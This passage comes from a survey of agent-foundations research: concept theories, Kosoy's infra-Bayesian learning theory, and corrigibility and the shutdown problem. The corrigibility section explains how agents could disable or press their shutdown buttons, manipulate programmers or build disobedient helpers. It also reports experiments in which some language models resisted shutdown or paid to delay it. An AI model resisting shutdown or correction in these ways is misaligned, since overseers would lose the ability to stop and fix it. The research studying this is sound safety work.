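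The two theories have some of the same weaknesses. Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, which is the kind of assumption Garrabrant wanted to avoid. They must also assign the same probabilities to what they observe. A superintelligent system would presumably predict many things much better than people can, so the theorem covers at most the observations that people and the system predict equally well. Even then, it shows only that a function from Bob's concepts to Alice's exists, and that function could be far too complicated for anyone to find.

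### Output and use since June 2024

This line of research has been more active in public since MIRI ended the team than in the three years before. Garrabrant's two frameworks date from 2020 and 2021. The factored spaces paper, Eisenstat's theory of condensation, and Wentworth and Lorell's paper all came out between December 2024 and the end of 2025, and several people have since explained or extended condensation. The increase is partly a matter of timing, because the factored spaces paper mainly restates and polishes an older result, and Eisenstat had MIRI's support when he published his theory. Wentworth and Lorell did not depend on MIRI.

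At least twelve people have published on these ideas since June 2024. Six of them wrote the factored space paper, and the others are Wentworth, Lorell, Demski, Kirchner, Gillen and Gillen's coauthor Chiang. Few of them work mainly on concepts. The group now includes people who never worked for MIRI and learned the theory from Eisenstat's paper or from each other's posts. Far fewer people have published on tiling agents.

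Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, are the most likely users of condensation. Demski suggests they could treat a network's internal activity as the questions and condense it into features that people can understand, or design new networks that store information this way. One of his readers thought condensation might help interpret the memory systems that AI agents use to store and retrieve documents. A May 2026 post on measuring how similar two neural networks are links to his review, but this is weak evidence that the theory influenced the method.

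Garrabrant and colleagues also mention interpretability as a possible use of factored spaces, but don't develop the idea. By 2021, Atticus Geiger and others had already applied a competing approach, causal abstraction, to neural networks. Causal abstraction uses a separate graph for each level. Factored spaces can represent things that those graphs can't, but someone would still have to show that this makes a difference when studying an actual network.

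Gillen says Resolution's project on concepts will build on condensation. Demski has proposed a simpler test that doesn't require a neural network, in which researchers would work through many more small examples by hand and check whether the best set of notebooks matches the concepts people find meaningful. Eisenstat's paper includes a few such examples.

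## The learning-theoretic agenda and infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy treats alignment as a problem in learning theory, because an AI system has to learn both how the world works and what its users want. Learning theory is the branch of computer science concerned with proving how fast a program can learn and how much it loses while learning. A theory of concepts can show that two agents divide up the world in the same way, but learning theory is needed to show how well either will act while it is still learning about the world.

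Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares the proofs she wants with those in cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, but can't stop people from using their birthdays as passwords. A proof that an AI design is aligned would also depend on assumptions, and somebody would have to check that they hold in the real system. Kosoy still prefers such a proof to a chain of plausible steps, any of which may contain an error or an unstated assumption.

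### Regret

Learning theorists measure a learner's performance by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than it would have if it had known the truth from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 with probability 0.6 and another pays $1 with probability 0.4. Over 1,000 plays, somebody who knew this would always play the first machine and expect to win $600. Somebody who plays the second machine 100 times and then the first 900 times expects to win $580, so their regret is $20.

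A regret bound is a proof that regret grows no faster than some function of the number of rounds, T. If regret grows like √T, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero, from about a cent after 10,000 rounds to about a tenth of a cent after a million.

Kosoy wants such bounds for agents nearly as general as AIXI. AIXI does well on average across all the worlds it considers, but people need an AI system to do well in the one world they live in. Kosoy describes two kinds of world in which no learner can guarantee this. The first kind contains traps, choices that nobody can undo. If one of two doors leads permanently to a good outcome and the other to a bad one, a learner that doesn't know which is which may choose the bad door on its first move and be unable to recover.

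The other contains passwords. A 20-digit binary password is short, but a learner may need 1,048,576 guesses to find it. So even a world that has no traps and a simple description can take a long time to learn.

Kosoy also objects to what AIXI values and how it judges simplicity. AIXI's goals depend only on what it observes, whereas people can care how many others have malaria without observing any of them. AIXI also gives more weight to hypotheses that describe its own observations simply. Physicists instead look for simple laws about particles or fields, which would become very complicated if stated in terms of the colors on somebody's retina. Kosoy hopes to fix these problems and use the result in "Physicalist Superimitation", a still-hypothetical method for getting an AI system to learn its user's values and act on them.

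### Replacing one probability with a set

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address another problem, which is that most regret bounds assume "realizability", meaning that the true world is among the learner's hypotheses. A learner much smaller than the world can't satisfy this assumption if each hypothesis has to describe the world completely. The assumption also fails when the world contains another agent as complex as the learner.

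An infra-Bayesian agent therefore uses hypotheses that are only partly specified. Each one is a convex set of probability distributions, also known as a credal set. "Convex" means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. The agent values an action by its expected reward under the least favorable distribution in the set and chooses the action for which this is highest. For a set C and a reward f,

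value(f) = the minimum, over every P in C, of the expected value of f under P.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the agent knows only that the chance of drawing red is between 0.3 and 0.7. A red ticket pays $10 if the drawn ball is red, and a black ticket pays $10 if it is black.

- The red ticket is worth at least 0.3 × $10 = $3.
- The black ticket is also worth at least $3, because the chance of black may be as low as 0.3.
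- The two tickets together are worth $10, since one of them always wins.

The agent would take $4 in cash over either ticket. An ordinary Bayesian would prefer at least one of the tickets to the cash. She has a single probability p for red, so she values the tickets at $10p and $10(1 − p). These add up to $10, so one of them must be worth $5 or more to her.

This way of making decisions predates Kosoy and Appel's work. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set", and in 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences. Infra-Bayesianism adds a theory of how an agent can learn which set is correct.

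Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a red ticket and $4. The chance of red can change between draws, even in response to the agent's earlier choices, as long as it stays between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent doesn't need to know how or why the chance changes. It can guarantee $4 a round by taking the cash, so its regret is how far it falls short of that.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, which makes this less pessimistic than it may look. If the chance of red is really 0.65 every time, the ticket is worth $6.50, and a low-regret learner that also considers the hypothesis that the chance is always at least 0.6 must eventually earn about $6 a round. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such a learner does at least about as well as the best guarantee that any of its true hypotheses provides. It may still miss opportunities that none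 of its hypotheses describes.

Partial hypotheses are useful when some parts of the world are much easier to predict than others. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot can use ordinary probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles, but it needs a set of probability distributions to describe the people around it, particularly since they may react to what it did before. The robot can learn that a cup falls when it lets go without first having a complete model of how its owner behaves.

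### Other agents and predictors

The same approach may help with the "grain of truth" problem, in which players' hypotheses leave out each other's strategies. Kosoy objects to solving it with reflective oracles because there are many of them and all the agents must use the same one, so somebody would in effect have to coordinate the agents' designs in advance. Infra-Bayesian players could instead learn a few reliable facts about each other and prepare for the worst on everything else. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) still describes the general problem as open.

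In Newcomb's problem, simple worst-case reasoning gives the causal theorist's answer. If box B may be empty whatever the agent does, one box guarantees nothing and two boxes guarantee $1,000. Kosoy and Appel dealt with this in 2020 by using a device they called Nirvana. A perfect predictor is never wrong, so they gave an infinite reward to every case in which she would be. An agent that looks only at the worst case then ignores those cases:

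| Choice | Box B full | Box B empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Infinite (impossible) | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Infinite (impossible) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent takes one box. It doesn't have to work out what would have happened if its algorithm had returned a different output, a step that functional decision theorists can't yet define. It can skip this step only because its hypothesis already rules out a mistake by the predictor, and that hypothesis needs justification.

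In Appel and Kosoy's 2025 framework, a single "action" can be a complete policy for an episode, so rewards can depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never came up. An agent that plays many episodes against the same predictor could learn from experience how her predictions depend on its policy. That would justify the dependence better than writing it in by hand, but it requires repetition. MacAskill's example with the bomb happens only once, and a bound on long-run regret doesn't determine what the agent should do in a single case.

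### Results from 2024 to 2026

Kosoy published *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* in May 2024, shortly before MIRI let its Agent Foundations team go. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks an option, or "arm", and sees what happens. Kosoy replaced the single probability distribution for each arm with a set of distributions, called a credal set, and proved that for a large class of such problems a learner can keep its regret to about √T over T rounds.

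Appel and Kosoy's paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory covers a much broader range of decisions. They define a measure of how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn, and prove that it determines whether regret can grow more slowly than some fixed power of T below 1. In one version of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, they reduce the growth of the best known bound from T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million episodes, that lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring other factors. The new bound depends more strongly on the number of states, so it is better only when there are enough episodes.

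Their method for learning the hypotheses is a prediction market, an idea they credit partly to Garrabrant's work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money when the market's predictions stray from what that hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The market therefore can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis, because that hypothesis's bettor would end up with more than the total wealth. Another bettor makes money whenever the market overestimates the agent's rewards. The method can take far too much computation to run in practice.

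*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without probabilities or rewards. The learner names a set of things that could happen next. It makes a mistake if what happens is outside the set, or if the set includes something the true rule forbids. For example, a program learning Python's syntax should predict that after "2==" the next character could be "3" or "x", but not "#".

Kosoy proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best learner makes in N rounds stays below a fixed limit, grows like √N, or grows in proportion to N. In ordinary online learning, only the first and last are possible. She assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, although this assumption is weaker when hypotheses can allow several outcomes.

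Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak returned to bandits in October 2026 and asked whether a learner could achieve low regret in a reasonable amount of time. Their first algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible for each arm. It starts with a small region, so the arms tend to look better than they are.
2. It picks the arm with the best worst case within this region and plays it for n rounds.
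3. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it.
4. Otherwise, the arm has paid about as much as the learner expected, apart from random noise.

Each enlargement multiplies the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n surprises. Each surprise adds at most about n to the regret. The other blocks of n rounds add about √n each, and there are at most T/n of them, so they add about T/√n in total. The best choice is n = T^(2/3), which limits regret to about T^(2/3). A second algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes look surprising enough, which reduces regret to about √T.

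Kosoy and Pathak say that they mostly proved the first bound themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement after they gave it their notes. They had already chosen the definitions and knew which number they wanted to lower, so this supports AFFINE's expectation that AI will help most with well-defined problems.

The efficient algorithms require the arms and the outcomes each to form a ball and the constraints on them to be linear. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, such as a triangle or a pyramid with a triangular base, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. This restriction is severe because the possible probabilities for any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Kosoy and Pathak also found a case in which an agent that knows the truth can plan easily, but one that has to learn it can't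 do so efficiently.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with conventional ones. Worst-case performance is a favorable test for infra-Bayesian agents because they maximize it.

### Who paid for the work

Kosoy never depended on MIRI as completely as Garrabrant or Demski did. When Petillo interviewed her about the value of theory, he introduced her as an independent researcher with support from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future. She also sat on the executive board of ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, according to MATS's *Agent Foundations*. By 2023, ALTER had announced a prize for work on her agenda. In 2024 she was a student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, advised by the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz.

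Her group, CORAL, is the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. In an undated proposal on Manifund, Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, wrote that she and Appel had spent about $400,000 in the past year. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid her directly, while the rest went to CORAL. Together with the acknowledgments in the papers, the proposal shows how her supporters changed:

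| Document | Funders |
|---|---|
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, May 2024 | MIRI, Effective Ventures, a Hebrew University scholarship |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | MIRI, Effective Ventures, ARIA, Survival and Flourishing |
| Kosoy's proposal, undated | ARIA, a donor lottery run by Effective Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026 | ARIA, Coefficient Giving |

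MIRI's support probably ended in 2024 or 2025. The 2025 paper doesn't prove that MIRI was still paying then, because researchers often thank everyone who supported a project at any stage. Her proposal lists both MIRI and ARIA as sources in the same twelve months, so the British agency's money arrived before MIRI's ended or soon after. MIRI had stopped by the time Mowshowitz published his 2025 guide for donors.

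Losing MIRI's support therefore hurt this agenda much less than it hurt the Agent Foundations team. Kosoy already had other donors and her own group and research plan. Three of her four papers in the table or text above came out after June 2024. She now has a position in the mathematics faculty at the Technion in Haifa.

Along with the group's independence, its familiar mathematics also helped it replace MIRI. Regret bounds are the kind of guarantee ARIA wanted to fund, and academic learning theorists can judge her theorems without sharing her views on AI. An equally independent group with less familiar mathematics might have had more trouble.

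The agenda now has other weak points. ARIA has supported the work since at least 2025, but this government funding could end. Kosoy also wrote or co-wrote all four theoretical papers, so losing her would probably hurt the research more than losing any one donor.

### Entry and distance from neural networks

Very few people work on the agenda. At least three have published as members of CORAL since the start of 2025: Kosoy, Appel and Pathak. Others contribute from outside CORAL.

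One objection is that the work is too hard for newcomers. Kosoy admits that most of her group's writing is technical and leaves readers confused about its purpose, and that she has repeatedly had to explain the motivation in private. Many people also assume that infra-Bayesianism is the whole agenda. Kosoy wrote her 2023 overview partly to correct this, and in 2025 Brittany Gelb published introductions to infra-Bayesianism on the AI Alignment Forum. Kosoy has also mentored newcomers at MATS and AFFINE.

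Soares had argued more broadly that adding researchers to the same alignment program doesn't help much. Kosoy replied that her agenda has many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel, and said she planned to put considerable effort into recruiting. Three years later her group is still tiny, partly for lack of money, so her reply remains mostly untested. Her Manifund proposal for a year's funding to hire and train a third researcher raised nothing. But the first risk she named in it was failing to find a suitable person. Pathak had joined CORAL by October 2026, so Kosoy eventually overcame both difficulties at least once.

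Critics can also object that the theory has little to do with the neural networks that AI companies are building. Kosoy answers that experiments alone can't show how a system will behave at a larger scale or in a new setting, and that a theory can improve people's intuitions even if they never calculate anything with it. For example, engineers think more clearly about engines if they understand heat, work and entropy.

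She also argues that any basic question about agency matters for alignment. If an AI system lacks some important part of agency, it probably can't protect humanity from dangerous AI, and if it has that part but nobody understands how the part works, the system is probably unaligned. This argument applies equally to every open question about agency, so it gives no reason to study credal sets before, say, the internal structure of existing networks. It also depends on the premise that people need a powerful AI agent to protect them, which someone who hopes to stop or delay such systems may not accept.

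Kosoy's more specific answer is a project on "compositional learning theory", which would explain how a learner can use the fact that complicated things are built from simpler parts to learn with far less data and computation. Kosoy thinks the theory might explain why deep learning generalizes as well as it does, or lead to competitive alternatives with stronger guarantees. Either result would connect her agenda to practical machine learning much more closely than the bandit theorems do. None of the papers from 2024 to 2026 described above is an attempt at such a theory.

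In 2023, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time. She wrote that most of the work was still ahead.

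## Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Kosoy hopes to prove that an AI system will learn what its users want. Corrigibility research is about whether people could still stop and fix a system that fails to learn this. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. Three of its four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Armstrong, was at Oxford.

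"Corrigibility" proposes that a system should at least tolerate correction and preferably help with it. The system should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, the system should repair it or tell somebody, and any new agents it builds should be corrigible too.

### What a shutdown button has to do

To get a problem small enough to analyze, Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have written a utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions:

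1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious method is to have the agent use the normal utility function until someone presses the button and the shutdown function afterward. Suppose normal operation has a utility of 10, shutdown has a utility of 6, and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. An agent that leaves the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, its expected utility is 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button.

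Making shutdown more attractive reverses the problem. If shutdown is worth 14, the agent expects 12 from leaving the button alone and 14 from pressing it. An agent that couldn't reach the button might try to alarm its programmers into pressing it by doing something harmful.

Soares and colleagues objected to adding penalties for deceiving people or tampering with the shutdown button, because the agent would then have a reason to search for ways of influencing people that don't meet the programmers' definition of deception. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no reason to search for such methods.

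### Utility indifference

Armstrong had proposed compensating the agent for whatever it loses by shutting down. When someone presses the button, the agent gets the value of shutdown plus a correction:

correction = E(normal value | nobody presses) − E(shutdown value | somebody presses).

In the example, the correction is 10 − 6 = 4. Shutdown is then worth 6 + 4 = 10, the same as normal operation. The agent expects 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it no longer has a motive to interfere. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then the correction is fixed and shutting down is its best option.

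But the agent has no motive to keep the button working either. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery and could save a little effort by leaving out the code that stops the machines in a shutdown. Normal operation would then be worth 10.1, and shutdown would be worth −100 because the machines would keep running. The correction would rise to 10.1 − (−100) = 110.1, so the agent would expect 10.1 whether or not anyone pressed the button. It therefore leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do this no matter how small the saving or how large the damage.

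The correction can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the expected value of doing nothing is 5. The agent could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of normal operation given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent that same value after tails, so the agent builds the arm because doing so raises its expected value from 5 to 10.

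Soares and colleagues noticed that this resembles evidential decision theory, and thought a better way of reasoning about alternatives might fix it. They were less hopeful about the construction machinery, because the compensation itself causes that problem. Even defining shutdown is difficult, because an agent partway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping at once, but would have to keep running for days to take everything down. When MIRI announced the paper in October 2014, it described "this simple problem in corrigibility" as "wide-open".

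### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, brought the problem to academic decision theorists. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) reduced the five conditions to three: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper online on June 19, 2024, five days after MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave.

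Soares and colleagues had examined particular ways of combining two utility functions. Thornley started from general conditions on an agent's preferences and planning, including that its preferences are transitive, that it prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and that it plans by predicting what it would do later. The agent also cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thornley proved that such an agent will try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. According to the abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, a more patient agent will also sacrifice more to influence the button, which is awkward because people want patient agents for long projects.

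Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to obey. Thorstad accepts that nobody can easily build an agent that always does what people want, and that even his dog sometimes disobeys. But he argues that this falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after people urgently told it to stop.

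Soares and colleagues had partly answered this in 2015. They imagined an agent that is meant to maximize people's internal satisfaction but is uncertain how. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Thorstad's reply therefore works only if the agent has learned to care about roughly the right things, and people want a shutdown button mainly in case it hasn't. He is right, though, that Thornley's theorem doesn't by itself establish a risk of catastrophe.

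The experiments that Thorstad reviews don't settle the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the three models they tested, so conflicting instructions may have caused much of it. None of these tests shows what a model with harmful long-term goals would do.

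### Preferences with gaps

All these theorems assume that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's own proposal drops this assumption by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run ends when the agent shuts down.

Suppose a short run is worth 6 and two possible long runs are worth 9 and 10. Thornley's agent prefers the long run worth 10 to the one worth 9, but has no preference between the short run and either of them. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the short run and each long run would also have to be indifferent between the two long runs. Thornley's agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

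From this and some other conditions, he derives a property called neutrality. A neutral agent never accepts worse results at the possible lengths of a run just to make some of those lengths more likely. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain she can't affect her chance of dying at any given moment, but still wants to use her time well.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to train such agents and tested it on simple ones. An agent repeats the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. The reward for each attempt is

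λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (score / best possible score for a run of that length),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the attempt, a is how many earlier attempts had the same length, and k is the number of available lengths. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier on the second attempt is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't remember what it chose before, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

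### What the training changed

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried the same reward on neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that gave them more time. They trained the agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent divided its choices between shorter and longer episodes, from 0 if it always chose the same length to 1 for an even split. Agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75, and conventionally trained agents scored 0. The new agents also collected about 74 percent of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the conventionally trained agents.

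In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues also reported a neutrality of 0.96 for a language model. On October 7 they announced that the order of the answer options had produced part of this result, and that they had rerun the experiments with larger models and a randomized order. In the corrected version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, they trained four language models on 2,048 prompts about imaginary tasks, such as analyzing a dataset for an economist. For each prompt, the model chose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. On new tasks, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after conventional training. With so few answers per prompt, even a model that chose at random would average only about 0.90.

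A harder test asked whether the models would pay to avoid an early shutdown, which they had not practiced. In one case a model is writing a legal brief. It has a 65 percent chance of shutting down early, with a brief that scores 3, and a 35 percent chance of shutting down late, with one that scores 9. It can write a script that reduces the chance of an early shutdown to 25 percent, but the time this takes lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 and makes the brief worse whenever shutdown happens, so a neutral agent would not write it. Cullen and colleagues also ran a version in which paying raised the expected score by only a small amount. These are the percentages of answers in which the models paid:

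| Model | Main test, conventional training | Main test, new reward | Small gain, conventional training | Small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

The new reward reduced the rate in every case, but the models still gave something up to change their shutdown time in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test, which a neutral agent would never do. Cullen and colleagues considered whether the reward had only made the models more random. That can't be the whole explanation, because randomness would push the rates toward 50 percent and two of them fell below it. The models also still changed their shutdown time in at least 95 percent of answers when doing so improved their work and they gave nothing up. But they were answering multiple-choice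 questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the results may not carry over to an agent that could copy itself to another server.

### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad thinks neutrality makes agents give up too much. Suppose an agent has time to collect one coin, but could press a button to get more time and collect two. A conventional agent would press the button, but a neutral one would press it only half the time, even if the extra time would let it collect a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that had the same amount of time. Thornley argues that neutral agents would still be useful in the real world, where they can't be sure when they will shut down and so have reason to work well however long they run. Nobody has tested this yet. People could avoid part of the loss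 by deciding how long an agent should run.

The problem that defeated utility indifference also applies here, because the agent might build helpers that disobey shutdown commands. In the discussion of the experiments, a defender of the proposal conceded that incomplete preferences alone don't rule this out. A neutral agent would build disobedient helpers if doing so improved the results at every length. The defender argued that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not use extra resources to hide what it was doing. These are reasons to expect less trouble, but they don't guarantee obedient helpers, as the fourth condition requires.

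The training may also fail for the same reasons as other alignment training. Thornley expects it to be more reliable because anyone can observe how long a run lasted, whereas good behavior is much harder to judge. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by checking whether neutrality carries over to new situations better than other trained properties.

Other researchers have begun to use incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies them to a game in which an AI system tries to serve a person's preferences and can block or cause its own shutdown.

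### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, keeps preferences complete but splits the agent's reward into five parts. From highest to lowest priority, they are waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The parts are weighted so that the agent can't gain by disobeying.

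For example, if the task reward can range from −10 to 10, the weights could be 43 for waiting, 30 for leaving the switch alone, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task. Acting without approval then lowers the agent's score by 86 points. In return, it could gain at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task, or 85 in total. Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the agent always waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone.

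This result is correct but follows almost directly from rewarding the agent for waiting. An agent that asks permission before every action would be slow, and its safety would depend on a person noticing when to refuse. Nayebi shows that an obedient agent can still do more harm than good. He also assumes that the person shuts the agent down whenever its action looks worse than stopping.

His theorem for many rounds allows for errors in learning the five rewards, and it addresses the fourth condition by requiring helpers to inherit those rewards. But it applies only to extremely impatient agents. Let γ be the value the agent gives to a reward one round later, relative to the same reward now. The theorem assumes that each of three safety margins exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times an upper limit on the reward per round. One of these margins is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while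 the upper limit is more than four times that weight because it also includes the three larger weights. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Even with γ = 0.1, the bound on the chance of failure includes a factor that exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the errors would have to be tiny. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about an agent that works on a project for weeks.

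Nayebi argues that the remaining task is an ordinary machine learning one, measuring the five rewards accurately. That task may be most of the problem, because an agent with an imperfect measure of truthfulness has a reason to look for misleading statements that score as true. Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of search. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave, for instance after a hacker has changed its values. But checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible.

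### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms would remove the conflict by giving the system no other goal. He proposed this in a 2024 series of posts that begins with *0. CAST*, short for "corrigibility as singular target". *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building large AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. The models would do useful work because those people asked for it. Harms also thinks people are more likely to survive if a system's goal is slightly off from corrigibility than if it is slightly off from human values, because a roughly corrigible system may still let them fix it.

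Harms has worked at MIRI, but it is unclear whether he did this research there. In an October 2025 interview, Wilbin introduced him as a MIRI alignment researcher, and MIRI listed him on its staff page the following spring. Soares gave him early feedback on the posts. None of this shows that MIRI paid for the original work, so his research is weak evidence that MIRI kept a corrigibility program after it shifted to policy.

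Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent designed to preserve its shutdown behavior above all else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Harms can answer that his target is broader, since such waste would not empower anyone, but then he needs to define empowerment precisely. Some readers of his posts thought he had turned corrigibility into an engineering problem, while others thought it still needed a theoretical breakthrough. A perfectly corrigible system would also obey people with terrible aims. The idea remains largely untested, and Wilbin wrote that essentially no empirical work had followed by the time of the interview.

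The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson would instead give the system the final goal of shutting itself down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), they argue that the system would do useful work to earn its shutdown, and that if it escaped human control and could reach its off switch, it would press the switch. This goal deliberately breaks the third condition, and the system might threaten people to make them switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson consider this danger less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

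### Why other fields took up the question

Almost anyone can understand the shutdown problem quickly. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the 2015 results as straightforward consequences of maximizing expected utility, which economists and philosophers already know how to analyze. Thornley then stated the problem as a list of conditions on preferences, many of which decision theorists had argued about for decades. Thorstad could reject the conclusions MIRI cared about and still write a paper about the assumptions. By contrast, a philosopher who wants to discuss tiling agents first has to learn why anyone would want an agent to trust its successor.

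Machine learning researchers could take up Thornley's proposal because it gave them something to train and count. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the first gridworld experiments in December 2025, and the researchers on the later experiments came from Oxford, University College London, Imperial College London, MIT and New College of Florida. Two programs for new researchers, the Future Impact Group and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, helped start the later project. Because the work was experimental, the researchers could also find their own mistake, corrected in October, by shuffling the answers. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning records of AI agents' work into shutdown tests, came out the same month and cites both the 2015 paper and Thornley.

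Language models that resisted shutdown in tests probably helped to attract attention too. The problem also became easier to study because researchers narrowed it. Thornley's three conditions don't require that an agent's successors and helpers obey shutdown commands, or that the agent repair a broken shutdown button. Utility indifference failed to meet the first requirement, and Thornley's own proposal doesn't guarantee it. Few of the newer papers address the broader aim of a system that helps people find and fix its flaws. Gillen includes corrigibility in the tradition that Resolution's team wants to continue, but it isn't among the team's first three projects.

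## What the cases show about depending on one organization

The five research lines fared very differently after June 2024. "Outsiders" here are people who were neither MIRI staff nor MIRI research associates.

| Research line | Leading figures, June 2024 | Outsiders then | Outsiders by late 2026 | New work since | Main payer since | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory and program games | Demski at MIRI; Conitzer and Oesterheld at Carnegie Mellon | The Carnegie Mellon group | Also researchers at Waterloo, Google and Anthropic | Theorems on program equilibrium and mutual prediction | Universities and AI companies | Yes, mainly by outsiders |
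| Logical uncertainty and trust | Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat | None on tiling that Demski knew of | Payor, Demski's students, a few authors of single papers | Sketched theorems on self-trust; Payor's short result | Probably the Survival and Flourishing Fund, then Resolution | Only just, mainly by Demski |
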